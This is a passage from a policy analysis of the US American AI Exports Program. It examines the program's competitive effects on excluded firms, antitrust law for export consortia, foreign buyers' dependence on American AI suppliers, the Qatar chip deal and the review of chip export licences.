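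Chinese industrial policy was also expensive. The *Taipei Times* commentary cites International Monetary Fund economists who studied 2010 to 2023 and estimated that China's support for favoured sectors cost about 4 percent of GDP a year and, by misdirecting resources, lowered productivity across the economy by about 1.2 percent. The two studies are compatible, since well-spread support can help the firms in a competitive sector even if the policy as a whole wastes money. Commerce's program is tiny by comparison, so the Chinese figures are a poor guide to what its introductions and referrals will do, though they are a warning about where a policy of this kind could lead.

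The evidence on export finance comes from a disruption at the US Export-Import Bank. Congress let the bank's authority lapse in July 2015 and restored it that December, but the bank then lacked enough board members to approve deals above $10 million until May 2019. Because the disruption had little to do with any particular exporter, it gave economists an unusual chance to study what happened when the support disappeared.

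*EXIM's Exit* (2024), by Adrien Matray, Karsten Müller, Chenzi Xu and Poorya Kabir, compares firms that had relied on the Export-Import Bank with firms that hadn't. The bank's former users saw their total sales fall by about 18 percent relative to the other firms, mainly because they exported less, and they also cut jobs and investment. Sales should hardly have changed if all their deals would have gone ahead without the bank. The losses were worse at firms where extra capital would have been most productive, which suggests the bank had not simply been propping up weak companies.

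This is the best evidence that federal export finance can produce extra sales, even in a country with large private banks. It probably overstates what the biggest AI companies would gain, because Microsoft can borrow cheaply and could lend to its own customers, which a small manufacturer cannot do. But the ministry in the hospital example needs $170 million whether the seller is Microsoft or a company with fifty employees, so federal finance could still determine whether a large firm makes a sale to a poor buyer in a country where banks are reluctant to lend.

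The study is also about losing finance altogether, whereas designation offers only a quicker route to a lender. If priority means the Export-Import Bank approves the hospital loan in four months instead of six, the gain is two months. That could matter a great deal if a Chinese supplier is ready to sign, but not at all if the ministry has already decided.

Commerce could find out which case is more common by recording, before officials step in, which supplier the buyer is leaning towards and what stands in the way of an American sale. It could then compare these deals with similar ones that got no help. The Institute for Progress wants benchmarks for the program's success, and this comparison would be a useful one. Without such a record, the program's results, like the $383 billion figure, will not show whether government help made the difference.

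## Companies left out and the effect on competition

Commerce published the packages it chose but has not identified any applicants it refused. As of early December 2026, no company left off the November list and no small-business association appears to have complained about it publicly. The case that the program harms competition therefore rests mainly on the program's rules and on some criticism that predates the Journal's report.

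### Who is missing

Google is probably the biggest AI company that leads no package. IANS identified four lead companies with Indian American chief executives: Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is also Indian American, so IANS would very likely have included Google if it were a lead company. Google could still be a partner in another company's package.

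It is less clear whether Meta, Oracle and Elon Musk's xAI have been left out. None of them was among the five companies named in early coverage such as Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* (2026), but the Journal reported a total of more than two dozen, so their absence is weak evidence that they were excluded.

If Google is absent, it is probably not because of a quarrel with the administration. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Google alongside Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Anthropic as a contributor to the Genesis Mission Consortium, part of a federal project to use AI in scientific research. Giving the government computing credits is better evidence of Google's goodwill than of the government's, but the two were working together in October, a month before the designations.

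A company can also earn money from a package without appearing on the list. Oracle runs data centres for OpenAI, so a foreign sale by OpenAI could bring Oracle more business. Google sells chips and computing power to Anthropic, which is a partner in two packages. Meta has released open-weight models that other American companies can build on. Nobody has confirmed that any of the 33 packages works this way, but such arrangements are common in the industry.

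### What happened to the other 45 applications

Commerce has not designated 45 of the 78 applications, but it may not have refused them all. It may still be reviewing some, and some applicants may have withdrawn. Others may never have reached a full review, because officials first check that a proposal is complete.

The 45 applications may also represent fewer than 45 disappointed companies, because one company can file several. AMD alone leads 11 of the successful packages, and other companies may have filed several proposals with mixed results. If Commerce refused 20 of the 45, for example, and companies that already lead a package had filed 12 of those 20, only eight refusals would have gone to companies that lead no successful package. The 78 also exclude companies that never applied.

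The U.S. Department of Commerce gives general grounds for refusal in its FAQs, and most of them restate the selection criteria. A more specific example is that a package may fail if someone associated with a consortium member is under criminal investigation over export controls. The package may fail even if no one has been convicted, and the lead company may not know about the investigation. This gives lead companies a reason to choose partners they already know well, which is bad for newcomers.

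Refused applicants may reapply, but this is less useful if Commerce doesn't tell them what was wrong with their proposals. Even on Commerce's own timetable, a consortium had to apply by about 13 April to be sure of an answer before the window closed on 30 June, and Commerce didn't announce any designations until November. The right to reapply therefore helps only if Commerce accepts revised proposals after the deadline. It probably will, because few applicants could otherwise use the right, but it has not given a date for another round.

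The lack of public complaints is weak evidence that the companies left out are content. A company that complained would reveal to its customers that the government had turned it down, and might annoy the officials who will read its next proposal.

### How the full-stack rule affects small companies

A start-up that made only harvest-prediction software for farmers, for example, needed partners for hardware, data, models and cybersecurity to join the first round, and the biggest supplier in each of those layers had to join the consortium. Few American companies can supply AI chips or large amounts of computing power, so those few had considerable influence over which teams could form. Microsoft could cover most of the layers with its own products.

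The Commerce Department softened the rule by letting a company join as many consortia as it likes. A chipmaker in Microsoft's consortium can also join a start-up's, but it may not want to, because each new partnership takes up lawyers' and engineers' time and the start-up will probably sell fewer chips than Microsoft.

Smaller companies can succeed in this process. Armada, which leads a package, is far smaller than Microsoft or IBM. But it sells computing infrastructure, which gives it a good starting point for assembling a stack. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a company that makes only an application could do the same.

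The ban on Chinese involvement could also affect companies that never join a consortium. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a law firm's note, warns that members will have to examine their own links to Chinese technology and those of their contractors and partners. If a start-up's harvest software runs on a Chinese open-weight model, no consortium can include it in a package, and the start-up might have to rebuild it on another model. A large developer can more easily keep a separate version for export. Reducing the use of Chinese AI is one of the program's purposes, as supporters would point out, but small companies may bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

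### What companies asked for in 2025

Commerce asked about these problems before it wrote the rules. Its request for information, published in the Federal Register in October 2025, asked what difficulties a consortium might have in covering every layer, what the trade-offs were of choosing more or fewer consortia, and how far the program should be open to companies outside any consortium. The department received 238 comments, which address the program's design and were written about a year before the Journal's report.

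SEMI (2025), a trade association for makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, asked Commerce on 13 December 2025 to treat chipmaking technology, older types of chips, and energy and environmental controls as basic parts of the AI stack. This would have made it easier for more of its members to take part as partners instead of suppliers. Commerce kept the five layers in the president's order but promised to interpret them broadly and invited applicants to describe energy and telecoms needs.

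SEMI also asked for "modularity", meaning that the layers should work together but remain separate units. This could matter a lot for competition, because a hospital that dislikes the cybersecurity software in a modular package can replace it with a start-up's product and keep everything else. Commerce did not require modularity. A particular sale can leave out some of a package's layers, but the consortium doesn't have to make its remaining products work with an outsider's.

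SEMI also asked for "honest brokers" to coordinate the companies while looking after the national interest. Commerce instead gave the coordinating job to the lead company, which usually has its own products to sell. This is simpler, and someone has to be responsible for the proposal, but the program provides no neutral person to settle disagreements between a small member and the lead company about whose product to offer a buyer.

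Commerce did roughly what SEMI wanted on foreign participation by allowing vetted foreign companies to join. An American company that offered only one layer could still enter the first round only as part of a consortium.

### The on-demand route

Commerce's main answer to this problem is the on-demand route, which opened on 30 November and doesn't require a full stack. If a foreign agriculture ministry already has servers and a model, the harvest start-up might need only a data company and a security company as partners. The president's order calls for full-stack packages, so Commerce seems to be interpreting it generously.

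As of early December there were no reports of anyone using the on-demand route, which is unsurprising after less than a week. According to the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Secretary and the other departments choose on-demand proposals through the same process as the standing packages. The original timetable for the packages allowed about 80 days from application to decision, and consortia that applied on the last day of the first round waited 139 days for the announcement. Many public tenders close sooner than that, so on-demand proposals will be too slow for them if decisions take as long.

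The on-demand route also starts later in a sale. A standing package goes on the menu without a buyer, and US officials can then help find one. An on-demand consortium needs a specific opportunity first, and Just Security noted in June that Commerce was asking these groups for a business plan and signs that the buyer was serious. Large companies with sales offices abroad are more likely to have both already.

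Commerce could reduce this disadvantage by finding the opportunities itself. Its March announcement described on-demand groups as forming around an opportunity "identified by the Program", which suggests that it intends to. But start-ups would still need to hear about these opportunities. Just Security complained that the government had given no public indication of what foreign partners needed, so many firms would be "none the wiser" about talks behind closed doors. If Commerce publishes each opportunity, the on-demand route could be more valuable to small companies than a place on the menu. Sharing opportunities privately with companies it already knows would mostly give those companies a second way to get help.

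A small company that wins an on-demand designation for one deal would also have to apply again for the next, while a standing package remains available. Companies outside both routes can still use Commerce's ordinary export services, which the program supplements, according to the American AI Exports Program website.

### How the program could weaken competition

No antitrust regulator or economist appears to have accused the program of reducing competition, but there is a reasonable argument that it could, in three ways.

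Cooperation inside a consortium is one possible risk to competition. Members have to discuss who will supply what, and for how much. This is harmless and probably necessary if they make different products, but competitors could use the discussions to learn each other's prices or agree which of them will bid in which country. They may also compete in the United States, where the same information would be useful.

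Nvidia's package has more than 50 members across five layers, so at least one layer must have eleven or more. Companies in the same layer don't necessarily compete, since a maker of network cables and a maker of chips both belong to the hardware layer. But in a group that large, some probably do.

Many of the packages also share chip suppliers. AMD is in 15 of the 33 and Nvidia is in 11, so as many as 26 could include one or the other. Rival packages may therefore run on the same hardware. Suppose three consortia each bid $100 million for a contract, and each bid includes $60 million of chips from the same maker. The chipmaker gets $60 million whoever wins, and the consortia compete only over the other $40 million. If competition cuts that part by 10 percent, the buyer saves $4 million, compared with $10 million if the whole price fell by 10 percent. The chipmaker might also learn about all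 three bids and could give one consortium better terms.

The program could easily increase competition, at least in chips. There were already few chip suppliers before it began. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, and AMD, its main American competitor, has the most prominent position on the Commerce Department's list. A foreign buyer who would otherwise have considered only Nvidia may now look at AMD.

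The third concern is official endorsement. A ministry with no AI experts may prefer a package that the US government has vetted, partly because the official who chose it can defend the decision if something goes wrong. An unlisted company with an equally good product then has to overcome an additional doubt. Once the ministry has trained its staff and moved its records onto the chosen system, changing supplier becomes expensive, so an early advantage could last for years.

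Just Security recommended supporting deals that are "sticky enough" to provide a basis for more American AI in the country. This makes sense if the alternative supplier is Chinese. But a customer who finds it expensive to switch from one American supplier to Huawei will usually find it expensive to switch to another American one too, so the policy's strategic aim conflicts with the interests of American newcomers.

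Foreign buyers can choose between the competing packages on Commerce's list or buy from a company that isn't on it, so the program is unlikely to create a monopoly. Its effect on competition still depends on whether buyers see several offers before they sign.

Just Security proposed a process that would give newcomers the same information as Microsoft. The Commerce Department and the Trade and Development Agency would turn a foreign partner's needs into a procurement memo and collect proposals from American companies. The partner, rather than U.S. officials, would choose the winner, and federal lenders would then support that bid if it was eligible. The current rules allow this process but don't require it, so an embassy could instead introduce the partner to only one consortium.

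### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law gives exporters more freedom to cooperate than companies selling at home. Its main statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but since 1982 it has generally not covered exports unless the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on commerce in the United States or on another American company's exports. If two consortium members agreed on the price they would charge a foreign ministry, and only the ministry was harmed, American antitrust law might not apply. If they got a chipmaker to refuse to supply an American start-up bidding for the same contract, the start-up might have a case, because the agreement would damage its exports.

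Exporters that want firmer protection can use one of two laws:

| | Webb-Pomerene Act (1918) | Export Trade Certificate of Review (1982) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Exports of goods | Exports of goods and services |
| How to get protection | Form an association only for exporting, and file its details with the Federal Trade Commission | Apply to Commerce, which needs the Justice Department's agreement |
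| Main limits | The group may not restrain trade in the United States or a domestic competitor's exports, or artificially raise or lower US prices | Similar limits, including one on unreasonably affecting US prices |

The Webb-Pomerene Act would suit an AI package badly because it could cover the servers but not the services, such as cloud computing and technical support, that make up much of the rest. A certificate would fit better. It specifies what the companies may do together and protects them from government antitrust suits over that conduct. A private company can still sue if the conduct breaks the certificate's legal standards, but it can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual three times as much.

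The program relies on neither law. In its April notice, the International Trade Administration stated that forming or joining a consortium "does not confer antitrust immunity", and neither does designation. The notice mentioned neither the Webb-Pomerene Act nor the certificates, even though the agency handles certificate applications. A consortium could still apply for a certificate separately.

The decision not to grant automatic antitrust immunity was probably right. Most of the cooperation the program requires is between companies with complementary products, such as a chipmaker and a software company, and ordinary antitrust law rarely prohibits that. Automatic immunity would mainly have helped consortia whose members compete with each other. Without it, those members have a reason to keep their prices and plans for other customers out of the discussions.

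Protection from American antitrust law would not bind foreign regulators. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, the European Court of Justice held that the Webb-Pomerene Act did not exempt exporters from European competition law, because the act permits export cartels but doesn't require them. A consortium that fixed prices for European hospitals could therefore face a case in Brussels even if it had broken no American law.

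## Foreign governments' responses and the question of dependence

A week after Commerce published its list, Qatar agreed a deal for up to 300,000 advanced American chips. Despite its timing, the deal almost certainly grew out of earlier negotiations rather than the plan. A declaration on AI supply chains that nine partners signed with the United States in mid-November wasn't a response to the plan either. For a government considering the packages on offer, the main worry is how much it would come to depend on the United States.

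### China's reaction

By early December, no Chinese official appears to have responded to the Journal's report or to the designations, although Chinese-language media covered both. *媒体：美国将于近日宣布AI领军企业支持计划* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state outlet Sputnik, summarised the Journal's story on 16 November without quoting any government's response. A day later, *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), from the Chinese financial newswire Cailian Press, relayed the figure of 33 packages and the opening date for on-demand applications.

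Chinese officials had objected to other American moves earlier in the year. China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026) reported one complaint in July, and Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported another from the commerce ministry in October. In September the foreign ministry criticised the head of Anthropic for urging Washington to curb China's AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

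Those complaints all concerned attempts to hold Chinese companies back. The exports program is a less obvious target, because it keeps Chinese companies out of American packages but doesn't restrict what they sell on their own. Beijing also promotes its own AI companies abroad, so its officials would find it awkward to object to the practice.

Diplomacy may also have encouraged restraint, though both this explanation and the previous one are guesses. On 11 November, Sputnik reported the US Treasury Secretary's announcement that the two countries had started a new round of talks on AI, and China was about to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

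### The supply-chain declaration

In *U.S., nine partners sign deal to secure AI technology supply chains*, published on 16 November by the Syrian news agency SANA, Alsaidi (2026) reported that the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration. The story appeared before 8 a.m. Washington time, only a few hours after the Journal published its report. Ten parties could hardly have negotiated a declaration that quickly, so the timing is probably a coincidence.

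The declaration fits an effort already under way. In August, the State Department launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). That program covers the materials needed to build AI systems, while the exports program sells finished systems. A government can easily want only the first. A country that makes chipmaking equipment, for example, might welcome a supply-chain agreement but still prefer to build its own models.

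### The Qatar agreement

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the Qatar deal on 23 November, agreeing to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 of them are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

These numbers are ceilings, so Qatar may end up with fewer chips. Commerce put the value at "tens of billions of dollars" but did not say which chips. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, all 300,000 would draw 600 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized gas power station.

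The agreement's security conditions require data centres to control who can physically reach the chips and who can use them remotely, and require operators to establish who their customers are ("know your customer"). Without the remote-access condition, a Chinese company that can't buy a chip could rent time on one in Qatar. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, will monitor compliance throughout the agreement.

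Very little connects the deal to the 33 packages. Commerce's announcement mentions neither the exports program nor the designations. It traces the deal to an economic partnership that Trump agreed with Qatar in May 2025, two months before he signed the order behind the program. It also compares the security conditions to those in earlier deals in the region. In November 2025, for example, Commerce authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia to receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each.

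The Qatar deal also has different terms. It covers only chips, whereas a package has to offer all five layers of the stack. Commerce told Qatar in advance how many chips it would authorise, while a designated consortium gets priority but no promise of approval.

A designated consortium could still make sales under the agreement, because someone has to supply the chips and run the American data centres, and Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft all lead packages. But the announcement doesn't reserve those sales for designated companies, and an American firm that wants to sell chips in Qatar probably gains more from the agreement than it would from a place on the menu.

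Two thirds of the chips will go to data centres that American companies run. Qatar will host these data centres and may benefit from the investment, but the American operators will control who uses them from day to day. Even QAI's share comes with continuing American monitoring. Qatar evidently thought these terms were acceptable in return for so much computing power.

### How a purchase creates dependence

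A country that imports a full-stack package depends more on its supplier than one that imports photocopiers. Several of the package's layers need continuing supplies or services, they may all come from one country, and replacing them is expensive. A country that imports photocopiers can buy the next ones elsewhere, and the old ones keep working in the meantime.

The effect of losing that supply depends on the layer:

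| Part of the package | What happens if supply stops | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the buyer's own country | They keep running, but the buyer can't replace or add to them | Spare capacity, or chips from another country |
| Computing power rented abroad | The service stops at once | A data centre at home, with a local operator |
| A model that runs on its developer's servers | The service stops at once | A local copy of an open-weight model |
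| Applications and security software | They may keep running, but without updates | A local company with the skills and legal right to maintain them |

The long list of American packages is good for competition but does little to make a buyer independent of the United States. A ministry that uses both Nvidia and AMD chips has some protection if one company raises its prices or goes out of business, but much less against a U.S. government decision, which could affect both.

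A buyer also cannot keep a Chinese supplier as a backup within the package, because the exclusion of Chinese technology is "near total," according to Simpson Thacher. The buyer could run a separate Chinese system alongside the American one, but would have to pay for both.

Switching costs can also weaken a buyer's position even if nobody cuts off its access. Suppose a tax office pays $50 million a year for an American package, and a rival offers an equally good system for $40 million a year. Retraining staff, moving records and rewriting software would cost $45 million. Over five years, the lower price would save $50 million, for a net gain of $5 million. But if the American supplier cut its price to $48 million, switching would save only $40 million, less than it would cost. The tax office would then stay with the American supplier and pay $8 million a year more than the rival's price.

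Government control adds a risk that an ordinary software contract doesn't have. American export controls can apply to a chip after it leaves the United States, including when its owner sends it to another country or transfers it to someone else in the same country. A ministry might therefore need American permission to transfer its servers to a state-owned company.

The US government can also change the rules after a sale. Three days after the designations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and extended licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. As in Qatar, this gives American operators easier access than local ones. A Malaysian data-centre company, for example, may need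 a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same country can import without one.

Access to models is also at risk, as the administration's export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed in June. A buyer that uses a model through its developer's servers may have no copy to run if that access is cut off.

European officials often have a different case in mind. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped providing services to the court. Even if so, the episode was alarming for institutions that rely on American software, because the sanctions raised doubts about whether the service would continue, and the court couldn't settle those by itself.

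Washington has good reasons not to use this power carelessly. If it cut off one friendly government for political reasons, others would notice, and American companies would lose sales. A sudden cut-off of an ally is therefore unlikely. Allies are less protected against gradual changes such as tighter licence conditions, slower approvals or limits on who may use a data centre, which Washington can present as ordinary security measures.

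### What buyers gain

Speed is the best reason to buy an American package despite the risk of dependence. American companies make the strongest models and design most of the leading chips, and replacing them would take a country years and a lot of money. If a hospital network waits five years for a domestic system, its patients go without the benefits in the meantime, and the domestic system may still be worse.

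A country that buys AI hardware can start quickly, as Saudi Arabia did. By 31 August 2026, systems with AMD chips and Cisco networking equipment were serving HUMAIN's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to a Cisco press release (2026). Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the three companies plan to add up to 250 megawatts of capacity from 2027 and that their joint venture aims for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. HUMAIN had existed for little more than a year and could not have designed competitive chips in that time, let alone found a factory to make them.

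The venture also started before Commerce had designated any packages, so it can't be credited to the program. If Commerce later counts the expansion among its results, it will be open to Just Security's complaint about approving deals that industry would have pursued anyway.

Officials say buyers can have both speed and control. Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce is offering the program to countries seeking "AI sovereignty", meaning control over how they use, develop and regulate AI, as a way to get it on American terms. Officials told Axios that foreign partners could keep control of their data and infrastructure, and pointed to a data centre that Reflection AI, an American model developer, is building with the South Korean retail group Shinsegae.

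Controlling data and infrastructure is valuable but addresses only some of the risks. A Korean company that owns the building and the servers can decide who enters and what data to store, but it still has to buy the next generation of chips from someone else.

The same is true of the remedies that IFP, the innovation think tank, has recommended for packages. It wants consortia to put infrastructure in the buyer's country where necessary and to use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while chips process it. This can stop a data centre's operator from reading a hospital's records. That protection is useful because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data that American providers hold abroad. But confidential computing can't stop the operator from switching the service off.

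IFP also suggests giving buyers a way to evaluate models themselves. A health ministry could then check whether an update had made a model worse at reading scans in its own language, instead of relying on the developer's tests. This would make buyers slightly more independent and cost much less than training a model.

A government can probably accept more dependence for some uses than for others. If a system that drafts letters stops working, officials can write the letters themselves. An outage in a system that helps run the electricity grid is far more dangerous, so a government could reasonably insist on a local copy of the model and a tested backup, even if the American service is better.

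### The National Champions Initiative

The administration's main answer to the dependence concern is the National Champions Initiative, which has almost the same name as the plan in the Journal's report. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, announced it at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Under the initiative, the Commerce Department is supposed to include partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages adapted for those countries.

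Kratsios said this would ensure "that no country has to choose between completing the stack and developing domestic AI", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. He advised governments to adopt the best available components now while their own champions worked on alternatives. He also said the United States was not pursuing "vendor-lock-in".

That promise is hard to reconcile with some of the program's other aims. The 2025 order, as quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, is part of an effort to "secure our continued technological dominance". American officials can want foreign companies to do well and still want them to remain customers, but these aims would conflict if a partner's champion became good enough to replace the American model.

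Under the program's rules, the International Trade Administration's exception for foreign champions lets them be the main supplier of models or hardware only in their home countries.

Under the exception, an Indian developer whose model works well in Hindi and Tamil could be the main model supplier in a package for India, which could bring it customers, income and experience of large projects. But the exception wouldn't help it sell the same model in Kenya, where it would need another route into a package or would have to compete with American consortia backed by US diplomats. The initiative could therefore help a company become a champion at home without helping it export.

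Kratsios's advice to buy now and build later also has a weakness, because new developers need early customers and government departments are often the most willing. If India's ministries have already trained their staff on American models, a domestic developer has to persuade them to switch, at a cost like the tax office's $45 million. But the developer also needs chips to train its model, and an American package may be the fastest way to get them into the country. The initiative is more likely to help domestic companies that have a part in the package from the start than those expected to come in later.

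In India, the administration also announced the US Tech Corps, a new branch of the Peace Corps that would send up to 5,000 American volunteers and advisers to partner countries over five years to help schools, health offices and farm services use American AI. Training local staff could make these offices less reliant on the supplier. But the Peace Corps said volunteers could also help "identify where AI procurements would be most impactful", so the seller's government would be advising the buyer on what to buy. A poor country with few AI specialists would find that advice useful but hard to check.

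The initiative only partly addresses dependence. It gives local companies a share of the work and perhaps a better chance of becoming competitive, but it doesn't give buyers another source of chips or any say over American licence decisions.

### Foreign companies in the packages

The foreign partners in Commerce's packages include HUMAIN, the Japanese telecoms group NTT, the Canadian model developer Cohere and the German software company SAP. Their participation is better evidence of foreign interest than a ministry's polite statement, since joining a consortium takes time and money. But the first round closed on 30 June, so they very probably decided to take part months before the Journal's report.

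These companies' participation is also an imperfect guide to their governments' views. HUMAIN's is the best guide of the four, because the company belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The Japanese government owns about a third of NTT, but an NTT partnership doesn't necessarily reflect Japanese policy. SAP and Cohere answer mainly to private investors.

Cohere is the most interesting case for the dependence argument because it sells itself partly on independence. In a press release of 4 November 2026 about a defence AI accelerator in Singapore, Cohere (2026) called itself a leading provider of sovereign AI to governments and regulated industries. Twelve days later it was a partner in an American export program. These roles aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a Canadian developer can offer a customer more control over its data and models while running them on American chips,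 which most of its competitors also need.

In September 2025, SAP announced a similar arrangement with OpenAI for Germany's public sector, a service that an SAP subsidiary would run in Germany on Microsoft's cloud technology. A German operator makes it easier to apply German rules and keep data in the country, but the models and much of the underlying technology are still American.

NTT has developed its own language model, tsuzumi, so it could be a candidate for the National Champions Initiative in Japan. In other countries, the program's rules would make it easier for NTT to contribute data centres, services or applications than to supply the main model.

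These companies' choices suggest that they see American technology as something to build on, not only as competition. The choices are much weaker evidence about whether the dependence is safe, because a company can profit from a partnership even if ending it would seriously harm the company's country.

### European and Chinese alternatives

The European Union had decided well before November to build more of its own computing capacity. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission first proposed up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and aimed to raise €20 billion for them. Europe would own the centres and decide who could use them, so European developers wouldn't have to rent computing power from American companies.

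Under that first plan, the five centres together would have had about 500,000 chips. Qatar's agreement allows 300,000, though the chips may differ in power. Qatar can move faster because it relies on American companies to run most of the capacity, while Europe wants more control and has to find the money, sites and customers itself.

European ownership would reduce the risk that a foreign operator switches off a service or hands over data. A European gigafactory would still depend on American chips, and therefore on American export policy, because no European company makes a close substitute for Nvidia's or AMD's. Europe has some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every manufacturer of the most advanced chips needs. American chip companies would also suffer if the two sides started cutting off each other's supplies.

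Stan mentions that Beijing cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas. That happened in October, before the Journal's report, so it can't have been a response to the plan, but it suggests that Chinese developers need their government's approval to expand abroad. If they do, a buyer that switched from an American supplier to a Chinese one would depend on Beijing's permission instead of Washington's.

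Both companies have released open-weight models, which reduce that risk. Once a ministry has downloaded a model, neither the developer nor Beijing can take the copy back. The ministry can run it without an internet connection and hire a local company to adapt it. The ministry would still depend on others for better versions and for chips, and it would have to test the model for security flaws and political censorship.

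A full Chinese stack, with Huawei's chips as well as Chinese models, would create much the same dependence as an American one. Countries that want to avoid relying on either power are therefore more likely to mix suppliers. They could own their data centres, buy American chips and keep copies of open-weight models from several countries.

Commerce's rules allow part of this mixture, because packages can include American and some European open-weight models, but not Chinese ones. A government worried about losing access could require a local copy as a condition of the contract. Commerce says it wants to reach "trusted" foreign buyers, and consortia's willingness to accept such conditions will be a good indication of how much it trusts them.

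## Faster export licences and the national-security criticism

A designated consortium that finds a foreign buyer may still need an export licence before it can ship chips. Designation can get its application reviewed sooner, but the program's rules don't make the application easier to approve. In November, most criticism of chip licensing was about licences the government granted outside the exports program, covering nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies.

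### How officials review a chip sale

The exporter applies to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For a designated package, the applicant may be the chipmaker or the server supplier, not the lead company. The review normally has four stages:

1. **Application.** The exporter lists the chips, the quantity, the buyer, the final user and the intended use.
2. **Referral.** BIS sends the application to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which usually have 30 days to make a recommendation.
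3. **Disagreement.** If the departments can't agree, the case goes to committees of increasingly senior officials and, in principle, to the president.
4. **Decision.** BIS refuses the licence or grants it, often with conditions on who may use the chips.

Officials first want to know who the end user is, which an address abroad doesn't establish. BIS confirmed in May that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is based in China, wherever the buyer is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Officials also consider the risk of diversion, which means someone passing the chips on to another user. A new company with an empty office and an order for 5,000 chips would be a warning sign. Military use is harder to rule out, because the same chip can train a translation model or help design a weapon.

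The outcome also depends on officials' starting position. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse a licence unless the exporter gives a strong reason to grant it, while in a "case-by-case" review they weigh each sale on its merits.

### What priority changes

In its April notice, the International Trade Administration offered designated packages "prioritized review processes for linked license applications". It didn't define "linked", but the word presumably covers licences for sales from the package. The notice requires every transaction to comply with the usual export-control rules. It doesn't replace a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, exclude any department from the review or drop any checks, so on paper priority affects the speed of review but not the standard.

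The notice also offers "engagement" with officials on particular transactions. This could improve a consortium's chances without lowering the standard. If officials are worried about a reseller, for example, the consortium could drop it and deliver directly to the ministry.

Faster reviews could still become less thorough if BIS has too few staff. Suppose 60 applications are waiting and officials finish ten a week. A new application would normally wait six weeks. If it had priority, officials could start on it immediately and spend the usual time on it, while the other applications waited slightly longer. But if designated consortia filed 20 applications at once and Commerce wanted them all finished in a week, officials would have half the usual time for each.

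Another risk is that officials will assume a designated package has already passed its security review. Commerce asked applicants about possible export-control problems but let them leave out end users they didn't yet know. For many packages, the licence application will therefore be the first chance to examine the actual customer. Nobody appears to have reported a licence granted with this priority yet, but the designations are less than three weeks old.

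### Promotion and control in the same department

Commerce has a conflict of interest, because one part of it promotes exports and another decides whether to allow them. The International Trade Administration once did both jobs. Congress created a separate under secretary for export controls in 1985, and Commerce moved the work to a new bureau two years later.

Both agencies still answer to Howard Lutnick, who also decides which packages to designate. If BIS refused a licence for a designated package, Lutnick would have to explain to a foreign government why his department had recommended a product it wouldn't let the company deliver. That gives him a reason to prefer approval, regardless of what the officials handling the case think.

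The other departments (State, Defense and Energy) are the main safeguard because they have less to gain from a sale, but this works only if their objections can block the sale.

Companies can also pressure the licensing process directly. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, led a $10 million lobbying campaign for chip sales to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). CBS's sources said he spoke to officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. Regular contact doesn't prove that anyone lowered the standard, and exporters have legitimate questions about complicated rules. But a small company waiting for a licence is unlikely to get that much attention.

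By early December, critics had applied the conflict-of-interest argument to the licences for China, but no prominent critic appears to have applied it to the priority for designated packages.

### The approvals for Chinese companies

On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of licence applications for two roughly comparable chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million of them, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

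BIS approved these sales outside the exports program. The records run from December 2025 to 11 May 2026, and Commerce didn't designate its first packages until November, so a designation could not have given any of these applications priority. The approvals are still relevant because the same bureau will review the designated consortia's applications.

The exact figure was 879,868 chips across 21 applications, according to an Associated Press story carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). It includes chips for companies outside China with Chinese parent companies, so some may never have been meant for China. The records described the chips as "approved, not shipped", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

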